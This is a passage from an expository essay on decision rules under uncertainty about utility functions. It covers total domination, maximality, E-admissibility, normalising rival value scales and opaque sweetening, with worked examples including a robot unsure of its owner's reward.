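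Conversely, if the utility set has at least two functions, no case of total domination holds for every choice of zeros. Adding a large enough constant to one function raises the losing option's value under that function above the winner's value under another. An agent that relied only on verdicts that don't depend on the zeros could therefore never use total domination. An agent with a genuine common scale can use it, but total domination never rules out an option that strict dominance would keep.

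### What behaviour reveals about the scale

When an agent learns its candidate reward functions from a person's behaviour, the data often do not determine the scale of those functions. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that the best policies stay the same if one multiplies all rewards by a positive constant or applies what is now called potential-based shaping. They proved that any other kind of change may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the environment.

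Shaping assigns a number Φ(s), a potential, to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the added rewards are

(γΦ(s₀₊₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₀₊₂) − Φ(s₀₊₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, which depends only on where runs start. In a table of expected returns this is a change of zero. A potential of −20 at the start, for example, turns u2 into u2 + 20.

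Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave open even when the learner has infinitely many examples. Their theorems have these consequences for the scale of expected returns:

| Data | Zero | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | open | open |
| Noisy behaviour, noise level known | open | fixed |
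| Noiseless preferences between lotteries over runs | open | open |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | open | fixed |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments of runs | fixed | open |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | fixed | fixed |
| The numerical return of each run | fixed | fixed |

Skalse and colleagues assume Boltzmann noise, under which a person makes fewer mistakes when the difference in reward between the options is larger. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how large that difference is, whereas the choices of a person who never errs show only which option is better. This inference requires knowing the noise level, because someone with rewards twice as large who is half as sensitive to them would behave identically. Skalse and colleagues warn that these results rely heavily on the exact form of the noise.

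Comparisons between fragments can fix the zero point of the reward because some of them compare a single step with the empty fragment, which has a return of 0. A person who prefers the step to the empty fragment reveals that the step's reward is positive.

Total domination needs the utility functions to share both a zero and a unit, so most of these kinds of data are not enough for it. For example, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) keeps every reward function that fits the feedback, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. If the feedback is that an expert's policy is optimal, the set includes the function that gives 0 at every step and the function that gives 1 at every step, since every policy is optimal under both. In a task of H steps, every policy then has a worst case of 0 and a best case of H, so total domination rules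 out no policy.

These constant functions also cause problems for criteria that don't need a common scale. All policies tie under them, so no policy strictly dominates another and every policy is E-admissible. Pareto dominance can still rule policies out. Lazzati and Metelli's rule for choosing a policy minimises the worst-case shortfall, and constant functions don't affect it because every policy's shortfall under them is zero. Their rule does need a unit, which comes from the bounds. If the expert is optimal under some reward function, the expert is also optimal under any larger multiple of it, so the worst case involves functions scaled up as far as the bounds allow.

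The unit can even affect which functions are in the set. In the version of the method that Zhou and Li use for their main theorems, a reward function qualifies if the best policy under it beats the expert by no more than a fixed amount. Dividing a function by 100 also divides the gap between the best policy and the expert by 100. A function under which the expert does badly can therefore qualify if it is divided by a large enough number, unless the program limits how small rewards can be.

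### Normalising rival value scales

Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when they are unsure which moral theory is right. One proposal is to weight each theory by one's credence (degree of belief) in it and choose the option with the highest average value. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) applies this idea to artificial agents and points out that a theory stated in "micro-utils" would get far more influence than one stated in "utils".

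*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) studies ways of removing such effects. A normalisation method rescales every function so that some statistic is the same for all of them. Range normalisation equalises the difference in utility between the best and worst options. Variance normalisation equalises the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Both cancel the effect of multiplying u2 by 10, so whoever writes down the numbers can't give a function more influence by choosing a smaller unit.

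MacAskill and his co-authors judge the methods by whether theories with equal credence get "equal say". They reject range normalisation because of cases like this one. Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer at the door asks where her family is. Range normalisation gives both theories equal ranges, so a lie is as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the first theory is only 0.000001%.

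Their argument for variance starts from a function that gives every option the same value and so has no influence on the choice. They measure a theory's influence by how far its utility function is from the nearest function of this kind. With ordinary Euclidean distance, theories have equal influence when their utility functions have equal variance. Other measures of distance lead to other methods, including range normalisation, so this argument alone does not settle which method to use. They therefore add a second argument for variance, based on how much a small rise in credence in a theory improves the decision by that theory's own standard. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by a collaborator on the project, is less optimistic and concedes that the search for a clearly best method failed in a certain sense.

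One practical objection is that the result depends on which options are used to compute the statistic. After range normalisation over the six options, C is still the minimax-regret choice. Adding an option H with utilities (−2, −40), which nobody would pick, increases the range of u2 from 13 to 52. Every normalised shortfall under u2 then shrinks to a quarter, and A becomes the minimax-regret choice. Without the renormalisation, adding H would not have changed the choice.

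Normalising separately for each decision can also produce cycles. When only two options are available, range and variance normalisation make the gap between them equally large under every function, so with equal credences the decision becomes a majority vote. If three functions rank x, y and z in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. MacAskill and his co-authors avoid this by normalising once over all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by their prior probabilities. They admit that this is much harder to apply, because it requires knowing how an option compares with everything the agent might ever choose.

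Ecoffet and Lehman's variance method takes a middle course by averaging the variance over the states the agent visits, so the scale and the agent's policy depend on each other. The variances stabilized in their experiments, but the method was more sensitive to irrelevant alternatives than a rival method that gives theories a fixed budget of votes.

A deeper objection is that more may be at stake under one function than under another. Equal say is attractive for a committee, whose members can complain of unfair treatment, but a theory cannot be treated unfairly in that sense. MacAskill and his co-authors discuss this objection and disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. The objection seems stronger still for a robot unsure of its owner's reward function. If mistakes would be ten times as bad for the owner under one candidate as under another,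 normalisation could erase information the robot needs.

Even a convincing normalisation may not be enough for total domination, which needs a common zero as well as a common unit. Ranking options by credence-weighted average utility depends only on differences between options, so normalisation methods used for that purpose only have to justify a common unit. Suppose we give u1 and u2 equal variance over the six options. If each function's zero is at its worst option, C's worst case is 1.37 and D's best case is 1.32, so C totally dominates D. If each zero is at the average option, C's worst case is 0.11 and D's best case is 0.22, so D is not totally dominated. The arguments for equal variance give no reason to prefer either zero.

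## Maximality: keeping what no alternative beats under every utility function

Unlike total domination, strict dominance doesn't require the utility functions to share a common scale. An option p strictly dominates q if u(p) > u(q) for every u in the utility set. It Pareto dominates q if u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u and u(p) > u(q) for at least one. An option is maximal if no available option strictly dominates it. The Pareto version of maximality also excludes any option that another available option Pareto dominates.

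In the six-option example, every other option strictly dominates E. Option C, with utilities (4, 7), strictly dominates D, with (3, 5). C ties with F, which has (4, 1), under u1 and is better by 6 under u2, so C Pareto dominates F but does not strictly dominate it. A, B, C and F are therefore maximal, and the Pareto version keeps only A, B and C.

Troffaes takes the criterion from Peter Walley's work on imprecise probability. For Walley, a decision maker prefers one option to another if they would pay some positive price to swap the second for the first, that is, if the lowest expected value of the first minus the second is above zero. Walley also counts an option as better if it yields at least as much in every state of the world and more in at least one. This extra clause makes his definition partly strict and partly Pareto, and it would eliminate F if the two columns of the table were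 states.

Total domination implies strict dominance, because it compares every pair of functions, including each function with itself. The converse does not hold. C strictly dominates D but does not totally dominate it, since C's worst case of 4 is below D's best case of 5. So maximality discards everything that total domination discards, and sometimes more. In Troffaes's coin example, total domination kept a gamble that pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Another gamble on the list pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Its expected payoff is at least 0.02 higher at every probability of heads that the example allows, so the first gamble is not maximal.

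Ruling out some of the utility functions never adds an option to the maximal set, because an option that is strictly better than another under every function is still strictly better under those that remain. With the Pareto version, ruling out functions can make an option acceptable again. If C and F are the only options and the agent learns that u2 is wrong, F becomes acceptable again because it ties with C under u1.

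### Maximal and optimal options

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every available option under every function. No option in the six-option example is optimal, because none has a utility of at least 12 under both u1 and u2. Bradley (2015) points out in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that when an agent has only two options and cannot compare them, both are maximal but neither is optimal.

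Maximal options are much easier to find. An agent can start with any option and, whenever another strictly dominates it, move to that one. Each move raises utility under every function, so the agent never returns to an earlier option, and with finitely many options the moves must end at a maximal one. With infinitely many, they may never end. In Bradley's example, the options are sure gains of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so there is always a better one.

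Bradley proves that if an optimal option exists, the optimal and maximal options are the same, provided "maximal" has its Pareto sense. Suppose r is optimal and nothing Pareto dominates p. Since r is at least as good as p under every function, p must tie with r under every function and is therefore optimal too. The strict version can keep more options. If we add an option at (12, 12), the Pareto version keeps only that option, but the strict version also keeps A and B, because each ties with it under one function.

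The economist Amartya Sen concluded from the distinction that someone who wants to bring about good outcomes should aim for one that is no worse than any alternative, because there may not be one that is at least as good as every alternative. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2014) summarises this lesson.

The maximal set is best understood as the options left after a round of rejections. Bradley compares such rules to a vegetarian's first pass over a menu, which removes the meat dishes without implying that the rest are equally good. A and B both remain but are not equally good, since adding A+, the slightly improved A from the small-improvement argument, would eliminate A but not B. Bradley also shows that any rule that never chooses a dominated option must choose from the maximal set, so a more selective rule can start from that set.

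### Necessary and possible preference

Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis, which helps people choose among alternatives scored on several criteria, arrived at much the same relations. *Evaluating Sets of Multi-Attribute Alternatives with Uncertain Preferences* (Toffano, 2020) gives an example in which the alternatives are apartments and the criteria are rent, floor area and garden size. An analyst who doesn't know how the client weighs these criteria has a set of value functions, one for each possible weighting.

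In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) ask the decision maker to compare a few reference alternatives, and they keep every additive value function that fits the answers. One alternative is *necessarily* preferred to another if it scores at least as high under all these functions, and *possibly* preferred if it does under at least one. Necessary preference is thus the relation in the expected multi-utility theorem. Possible preference holds in at least one direction between any two alternatives, but it is not transitive. In the six-option example, D is possibly preferred to A (under u2) and A to C (under u1), but D is not possibly preferred to C.

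An option is maximal if it is possibly preferred to each of the others. C is maximal because it beats A under u2 and B under u1. The utility function can differ between comparisons, whereas E-admissibility requires a single function under which the option is at least as good as all the others.

Ahti Salo and Raimo Hämäläinen, working with imprecise statements about weights, distinguish absolute from pairwise dominance. Absolute dominance compares the alternatives' whole ranges of values, as total domination does, while pairwise dominance compares their values under the same weights each time. C dominates D pairwise but not absolutely.

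In this field the set of value functions usually shrinks as the client answers questions. Two of the alternatives Toffano uses score (11, 1) and (10, 4) on two criteria. The first is better only when the weight on the first criterion is above 3/4, so neither dominates if every weight from 0 to 1 is possible. Once the analyst learns that the weight is at most 2/3, (10, 4) strictly dominates, because it scores 1/3 higher at that weight and leads by more at every lower one.

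### Options that are almost dominated

Bradley's main complaint about maximality is that it discards too little. Take a coin of completely unknown bias, so that its probability of heads, x, may be anything from 0 to 1, and three bets:

- a pays £1 if the next toss lands heads.
- b pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads.
- b′ is b with a small extra payment ε, whatever happens.

The expected payoffs of a, b and b′ are x, x¹⁰ and x¹⁰ + ε. Bet a Pareto dominates b, since x is greater than x¹⁰ except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. Because of those ties, only the Pareto version of dominance rules out b. Neither version rules out b′, but it seems wrong to treat b′ as a serious contender. If ε is a penny, b′ is better than a only when the chance of heads is below about 1% or above about 99.9%, and never by more than a penny. At a chance of 77%, a is better by almost 69 pence.

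Bradley responds by treating maximality as necessary but not sufficient for a reasonable choice. The more selective rules in the paper each have some flaw, and several of them don't discard b′. Maximin, for instance, selects b′, because a and b might be worth nothing while b′ is always worth at least ε.

One can also question the set of probabilities. Bet b′ survives only because the set includes probabilities of heads very close to 0 or 1. If the decision maker assumes that the chance of heads is between 2% and 99%, a strictly dominates b′. Many almost dominated options probably survive only because someone included a few extreme functions for safety.

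The objection is also weaker when the utility functions vary and the probabilities don't. In the six-option example, an option with utilities (4.01, 1) would be maximal, even in the Pareto sense. It is better than C by 0.01 under u1 and worse by 6 under u2. This looks like Bradley's case, but Bradley can compare a penny with 69 pence because both are money. The agent needs a common unit to call 0.01 under u1 small and 6 under u2 large. With such a unit, researchers can use a criterion that requires a minimum margin. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, describe one due to Danielson and Ekenberg, which ranks one option above another if it is better by at least a fixed amount t under every admissible combination of probabilities and utilities.

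### Opaque sweetening

The other main objection is that maximality sometimes discards too much. It comes from a puzzle in *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). Suppose a fair coin determines which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B, and someone adds a small bonus, worth 1 under both u1 and u2, to the left box. The agent may take one box.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
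| Left box | A + 1: (13, 1) | B + 1: (1, 13) | (7, 7) |
| Right box | B: (0, 12) | A: (12, 0) | (6, 6) |

The left box has the higher expected utility under both functions, so the right box is not maximal. Yet the agent prefers neither prize, whether the choice is between A + 1 and B (if the coin landed heads) or between B + 1 and A (if it landed tails). The agent can therefore be sure that the left box does not contain a prize it prefers, but maximality still forbids taking the right box. Total domination forbids it too, because the left box's lowest expected utility, 7, is above the right box's highest, 6.

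Hare gives arguments on both sides. One argument for allowing either box is that an agent who could look inside would have no preference, and it seems acceptable to defer to a better-informed version of oneself. Hare calls the corresponding theory deferentialism. A review of his later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a version about rescues. Someone might have no preference between saving one person in three hours and saving a different person in two and a half. Deferentialism allows them to still have no preference when they don't know which person is in which situation.

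On the other hand, the bonus is a reason to take the left box, and the agent knows of no reason to take the right one. Hare also compares the puzzle with a simpler game, in which a single closed box contains A or B and the agent may take it with or without the bonus. Refusing the bonus there would be absurd. The chances of each prize are the same in both games, so if only these chances matter, the agent must take the left box too. Hare leans towards this answer and calls the theory behind it prospectism. On this theory, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one way of completing the agent's preferences.

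### Against letting the functions decide

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, rejects the principle that an agent must choose an option whenever its expected value is higher under every function. In her example, a donor is choosing between a meals programme for the homeless and an arts programme in a low-income school, and considers neither gift better. One office is to the east and one to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and could use a lift. Driving east has the higher expected value under every value function. Schoenfield thinks the donor may still drive west, because they know that going east will not lead to a better outcome.

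She argues that we care about expected value because it helps us get good outcomes when we are unsure what our actions will bring. If an agent is certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other, a theory that still requires one of them has what she calls an "expected-value fetish". She grants that many people feel the donor should help the traveller. She suggests that driving west may show a bad character without being wrong, or that people may be thinking of ordinary cases, in which one programme might well be better.

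Bales and colleagues reach the same verdict from a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an action is permissible if its outcome in every state of the world is no worse than that of any alternative. They also reject Hare's argument from reasons. Suppose a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop, then adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and the charity also adds a suit to both boxes. Each box gives the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right box has the dollar, so counting reasons item by item favours the right. But the recipient badly wants the casual voucher together with the suit, and only the left box can provide both. Reasons therefore have to apply to whole outcomes, and in Hare's puzzle no whole outcome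 on the left is preferred to the outcome on the right in the same state.

They also find a mismatch in the comparison with the single box. With one box, the agent should take the bonus however likely A is, but with two, the verdict depends on how likely the left box is to contain A. If that probability is 1/6, the expected utilities are (3, 11) for the left box and (10, 2) for the right, and prospectism permits either. With the numbers used here, the left box is better under both utility functions only when the probability is between 11/24 and 13/24.

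### Arguments for taking the bonus

More recent papers mostly defend the left box, though they also find difficulties. Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), argues that agents should compare lotteries by stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are not comparable. Roughly, one lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and a higher chance for some outcome. The left box stochastically dominates the other box.

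Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, try to show that the agent has to be indifferent between the boxes before anyone adds the bonus. They start from outcomes that nobody has trouble comparing. An apple is better than poison in every respect, and so is an orange. Someone offered an apple on heads and poison on tails should be indifferent to swapping the two, as long as the coin is fair. Now take three equally likely states:

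| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | apple | orange | poison |
| G2 | poison | orange | apple |
| G3 | orange | poison | apple |
| G4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it by a swap between poison and a fruit, so the agent should be indifferent at every step and hence between G1 and G4. The sure-thing principle lets an agent ignore states where the options have the same outcome. G1 and G4 both give poison in state 3, so the agent must be indifferent between "apple in state 1, orange in state 2" and the reverse. These are the two boxes without the bonus, so adding a bonus to one makes it better than the other.

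The argument does not assume that apples and oranges are comparable. Anyone who rejects it must give up transitivity, the sure-thing principle, or indifference to which side of a fair coin gives a fruit and which gives poison, and the last is hard to deny.

Francis and Gustafsson also answer the argument from deference. Suppose one bet gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. The agent knows it will prefer one bet to the other once the coin has landed, but it should still be indifferent now, so an agent should not always copy the attitudes of its better-informed self. They answer Schoenfield's claim about what expected value is for by saying that agents care about the features that make outcomes good, such as pay and fulfilment in a career, and not about overall rankings as such. The same reply applies to Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance. A job with $160,000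 and 35 days of holiday may be preferable to an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, since the gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days, even if the agent would not prefer the first job to either of the others if offered for certain.

Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* contains the most awkward case for this side. With its numbers scaled to match those here, the agent can either pay a fee of 0.125 for the left box or roll a die. If the die lands on 1, the agent gets the right box, and otherwise it gets the left box free. Paying has expected utility 6.875 under both functions, and rolling has about 6.83, so maximality rules out the roll. But five times in six, an agent that pays buys what the die would have given it free, and the other time it doesn't prefer what it gets to what the die would have given it. Doody finds it hard to believe that anyone must pay. But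 he proves that permission to roll conflicts with transitivity, dominance and a principle about balancing gains and losses that applies only where no state contains incomparable outcomes. He concludes that defenders of the right box should probably abandon transitivity, and that those who would pay owe an explanation.

If Francis and Gustafsson are right, there is one. The right box is exactly as good as the left box without its bonus, so a one-in-six chance of getting the right box lowers the expected value by a sixth of the bonus, about 0.167, which is more than the fee.

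Schoenfield permits both boxes in Hare's original puzzle, as do Bales and colleagues. Even if they are correct, discarding the right box does little harm, because an agent that follows maximality just never uses one of its permissions. Doody's case is more serious. Bales and colleagues also state, without relying on it, a stronger principle that would require the roll, since rolling is never worse and sometimes better. Francis and Gustafsson show that a principle of this kind produces cycles. Suppose there are three equally likely states, in which the first gamble gives A+, B and A, the second gives A, A+ and B, and the third gives B, A and A+. The principle ranks the first gamble above the second because its prize is better in state 1 and incomparable in the other two. For the same reason, it ranks the second above the third because of state 2, and the third above the first because of state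 3, although all three gambles offer the same prizes with the same chances.

None of this is a problem for a robot that doesn't know whether its owner has u1 or u2, and neither is Lederman's objection to independence. Schoenfield's principle applies only to an agent that is certain neither outcome is better, but the robot is certain that one of the boxes contains the prize its owner prefers.

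## E-admissibility: keeping what is best under at least one utility function

An option is E-admissible if no available option has a higher utility under at least one function in the utility set, the same function for every comparison. In the six-option example, A is best under u1 and B is best under u2, so both are E-admissible. C is not, because A is better under u1 and B is better under u2.

C is still not E-admissible if the utility set also contains every blend of u1 and u2. With weight w on u1, A has utility 12w, B has 12 − 12w and C has 7 − 3w. C is at least as good as A only if w is at most 7/15 (about 0.47), and at least as good as B only if w is at least 5/9 (about 0.56). No weight meets both conditions, so C is never best. D and E are worse than C under every blend and F is never better than C, so A and B are the only E-admissible options.

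The "E" stands for "expectation". Troffaes traces the criterion to the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Isaac Levi, who set it out in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). Levi's theory covers utilities as well as probabilities. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), he says it is extremely unrealistic to assume that people assign a number to every possible consequence, but realistic to assume they have a set of permissible utility functions.

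In multi-criteria decision analysis, the same property is called potential optimality. Hazen studied it in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* (1986) for a decision maker who has stated only some preferences. An alternative is potentially optimal if it is best under at least one utility function that has the assumed form and is consistent with those preferences. Hazen applied the idea to a well-known nuclear siting study. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) gives conditions for checking dominance and potential optimality when the decision maker knows only linear constraints on the criteria weights.

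Every E-admissible option is maximal, because an option that is best under some utility function cannot be worse than another option under all of them. An agent that follows E-admissibility therefore also takes the bonus in Hare's puzzle of the two boxes. With two options, maximality and E-admissibility select the same options. With finitely many options, at least one is always E-admissible, and ruling out utility functions never makes another option E-admissible.

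Ties can still make poor options E-admissible. If only C and F are available, F is E-admissible because it ties with C under u1. Bradley therefore also removes Pareto-dominated options from the E-admissible set.

### The theorem on randomised options

No single option beats C under both functions, but a randomised option does. If the agent takes A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, its expected utility is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 under u1 and 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 under u2, against 4 and 7 for C. Any other probability of A between 1/3 and 5/12 also beats C under both functions. So if the agent can randomise, C is not maximal either.

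Randomising over the other options never produces something better than an E-admissible option under every utility function in the set. Troffaes explains that if an option is at least as good as every other option under some function u, it is also at least as good under u as any average of them.

Walley proved that the converse holds under certain conditions (it is Theorem 3.9.5 of his 1991 book). Suppose that the agent can randomise among its options and that the utility set is

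- convex, so that it contains every blend of its members;
- closed, so that it contains the limit of any sequence of its members; and
- bounded.

Then an option is maximal exactly when it is E-admissible. Walley worked with sets of probabilities, which are always bounded.

The proof treats the problem as a game. Let q be an option that is not best under any function in the set. One player picks an option p, the other picks a function u from the set, and the first player receives u(p) − u(q). If the other player picks u first, the first player can always reply with an option that gives a positive payoff, because q is not best under u. Since the utility set is closed and bounded, some u minimizes the payoff from the first player's best reply, and this minimum, m, is positive.

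The order of moves makes no difference when both players can average their moves, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Randomising averages the options and blending averages the functions, so the first player can secure m even when moving first. Some option p therefore has u(p) ≥ u(q) + m for every u in the set, and p strictly dominates q.

For C, the second player's best move is the equal blend, which gives A and B a utility of 6 each and C a utility of 5.5, so m is 0.5. The first player can secure this by choosing A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. This mixture has expected utilities (4.5, 7.5), 0.5 more than C under each function.

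Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, strengthen the result by showing that the option that beats q can always be a mix of only E-admissible options, as it is here. They also show that the theorem holds for open sets, which contain none of their boundary, if the agent randomises among finitely many options.

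A randomised mix of E-admissible options need not be E-admissible. In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) prove that a mix is E-admissible exactly when all the options it might select are best under the same utility function in the set. Mixes of A and B are E-admissible if the set contains the equal blend, because A and B are both best under it.

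The forum post *A fungibility theorem* gives the theorem a practical reading. Someone who cares about several things, such as their own welfare and that of others, and whose policy could be improved on every count, has reason to start maximising some weighted sum of them. This can go wrong when options tie. Only the equal blend of u1 and u2 favours a mix better than C, and A, B and all their mixes tie under that blend. An agent that maximised it and happened to pick A would lose 7 under u2 compared with C.

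### What happens without blends or without closure

Suppose the utility set contains only u1 and u2. A fair coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 6 under each function, and no option, randomised or not, does better under both. The toss is therefore maximal, but it is not E-admissible, because A is better under u1 and B is better under u2. If the equal blend of u1 and u2 is added to the set, the toss becomes E-admissible as well, because it ties with A and B at 6 under the blend.

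Closure also matters, as Schervish and colleagues show with an example of three acts. The example has one utility function and three states with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, but one could equally treat the columns as three utility functions and the probabilities as the weights used to blend them.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
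| f2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | p1 |
| g | -1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 2p1 + p2 |

The set contains the distributions in which p1 is at most 1/3 and p2 is at most 2p1, except that p2 must be strictly below 2p1 when p1 is 0.2 or less. It is convex, but part of one edge is missing.

Act g is never best. It can match f1 only on the edge where p2 = 2p1, and every point of that edge in the set has p1 above 0.2, which makes f2 better than both.

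Yet no mix of f1 and f2 strictly dominates g. Close to the missing part of the edge, g is worth almost 0.2, while a mix with any chance of f2 is worth less than 0.2 by a fixed amount. f1 alone does not strictly dominate g either, because the two tie on the part of the edge that the set includes. So g is maximal but not E-admissible, even though the agent can randomise. Adding the single distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), under which all three acts are worth 0.2, would make g E-admissible.

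The example depends on strict dominance. The Pareto version of maximality discards g, because f1 is at least as good as g under every utility function in the set and better under most of them.

Sets that lack part of their boundary can arise naturally. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives the example of someone who is sure that a coin is unfair, so their set of probabilities excludes the value 1/2. But a set made up of finitely many utility functions and all their blends is always closed and bounded, so this exception does not apply to an agent that stores a finite list of candidate rewards and admits all blends of them.

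### Are blends of permissible functions permissible?

Whether the fair toss is acceptable depends on whether the equal blend is in the utility set. Choices among three or more options can reveal whether it is, but pairwise preferences can't, because adding blends to a set doesn't change them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2010), in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, show how to construct, for any probability distribution, a finite set of options that are all acceptable exactly when that distribution belongs to the agent's set. For the equal blend, one such set contains A, B and an option worth (6, 6). All three tie under the equal blend, and under every other blend A or B is better than (6, 6).

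Levi requires sets of probabilities to be convex, but Seidenfeld and colleagues do not, and they defend this with a medical example. Treatment T1 works if the patient does not have a certain allergy, and T2 works if the patient does. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. Under T3, the doctor gives T1 if the weather is cloudy and T2 if it is sunny. Using T3 also lowers the value of the outcome by 0.01. One expert thinks the chance of an allergy is 40% and the chance of sun is 20%. The other puts them at 60% and 80%. Both are certain the weather has nothing to do with allergies.

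| Treatment | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Even blend of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| T2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| T3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

T3 is best under the blend, though neither expert would choose it. Averaging the two distributions creates a correlation that neither expert believes in. Under the blend, the chance of an allergy is 50% overall but 56% if the day is sunny. With blends in the set, E-admissibility therefore lets the doctor give up some value to use irrelevant information about the weather. E-admissibility rules T3 out if the set contains no blends, while maximality keeps it in both cases.

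*On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) builds a formal theory of irrelevance from an example that Seidenfeld used against convex methods of this kind. In that theory, judging one thing irrelevant to another has very strong consequences. The paper suggests that these consequences might support an argument for E-admissibility over criteria based on pairwise comparisons.

T3 has some merit as a compromise, however, because both experts rate it above a fair coin toss between T1 and T2, which is worth 0.50 to each of them. Expert 1 expects cloud, which leads to T1, and expert 2 expects sun, which leads to T2, so each expects T3 to lead to the treatment they favour.

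The example also does not carry over to a set of utility functions with settled probabilities. If everyone agrees on the chance of sun and agrees that sun is independent of the allergy, T3 is a randomised choice between T1 and T2 with a fee. It is therefore worse than at least one of T1 and T2 under every utility function and every blend.

Another difficulty arises when probabilities and utilities both vary. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, combines every permissible probability distribution with every permissible utility function. He reports an objection based on two people whose probabilities and utilities both differ. An agent that wants to keep exactly the preferences these two people share cannot pair one person's probabilities with the other's utilities, because some of the resulting pairs violate a shared preference. Levi calls this objection serious but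 thinks he can answer it. The objection does not arise when probabilities are settled, because a blend of u1 and u2 respects every preference they share.

For utility functions, the case for including blends seems strong. Suppose a robot could choose A, B or a safe option worth 11 under both functions. If the set contains only u1 and u2, E-admissibility rules out the safe option, because under each function either A or B is worth 12. The robot would have to take A or B and risk getting nothing, even though the safe option is best under every blend that gives u1 a weight between 1/12 and 11/12. These weights can represent degrees of belief that the robot has not ruled out, if it doesn't know which function is right, or compromises between the members of a committee.

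*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) studies how to reward forecasters who report a set of probabilities. It counts two sets as equivalent if both give the same range of expected scores under every scoring rule and for every report, and proves that this happens exactly when the sets are the same once all blends are added. That suits decision rules that use only the ranges, but E-admissibility can treat equivalent sets differently. The set containing just the two medical experts is equivalent to the set of all their blends, yet only the larger set makes T3 acceptable.

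### Six bets on a coin

Troffaes's six bets on a coin, whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%, separate all of these criteria.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | -0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

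Bet 2 is best if the probability of heads is below 40%, bet 3 if it is between 40% and two thirds, and bet 1 if it is higher. These three bets are therefore E-admissible. Bet 5 is not, because it is better than bet 3 only when the probability of heads is below 35%, and bet 2 is then worth at least 2.60, which is more than bet 5 is worth. But bet 5 is maximal, because no single bet is always better than it.

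The next table lists the options that each criterion leaves, with the six-option example for comparison. The criteria in the first three rows rule options out, and the rules in the remaining rows pick one.

| Criterion | Coin bets | Six options |
|---|---|---|
| Total domination | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | A, B, C, D, F |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 | A, B, C, F |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 | A, B |
| Maximin | 5 | C |
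| Highest best case | 2 | A, B |
| Minimax regret | 5 | C |

In both examples, maximin and minimax regret pick an option that is not E-admissible. This can happen because an option may avoid doing very badly without being the best under any of the utility functions. Bet 5, for example, never falls more than 0.53 short of the best bet, while bet 3 can fall 0.60 short.

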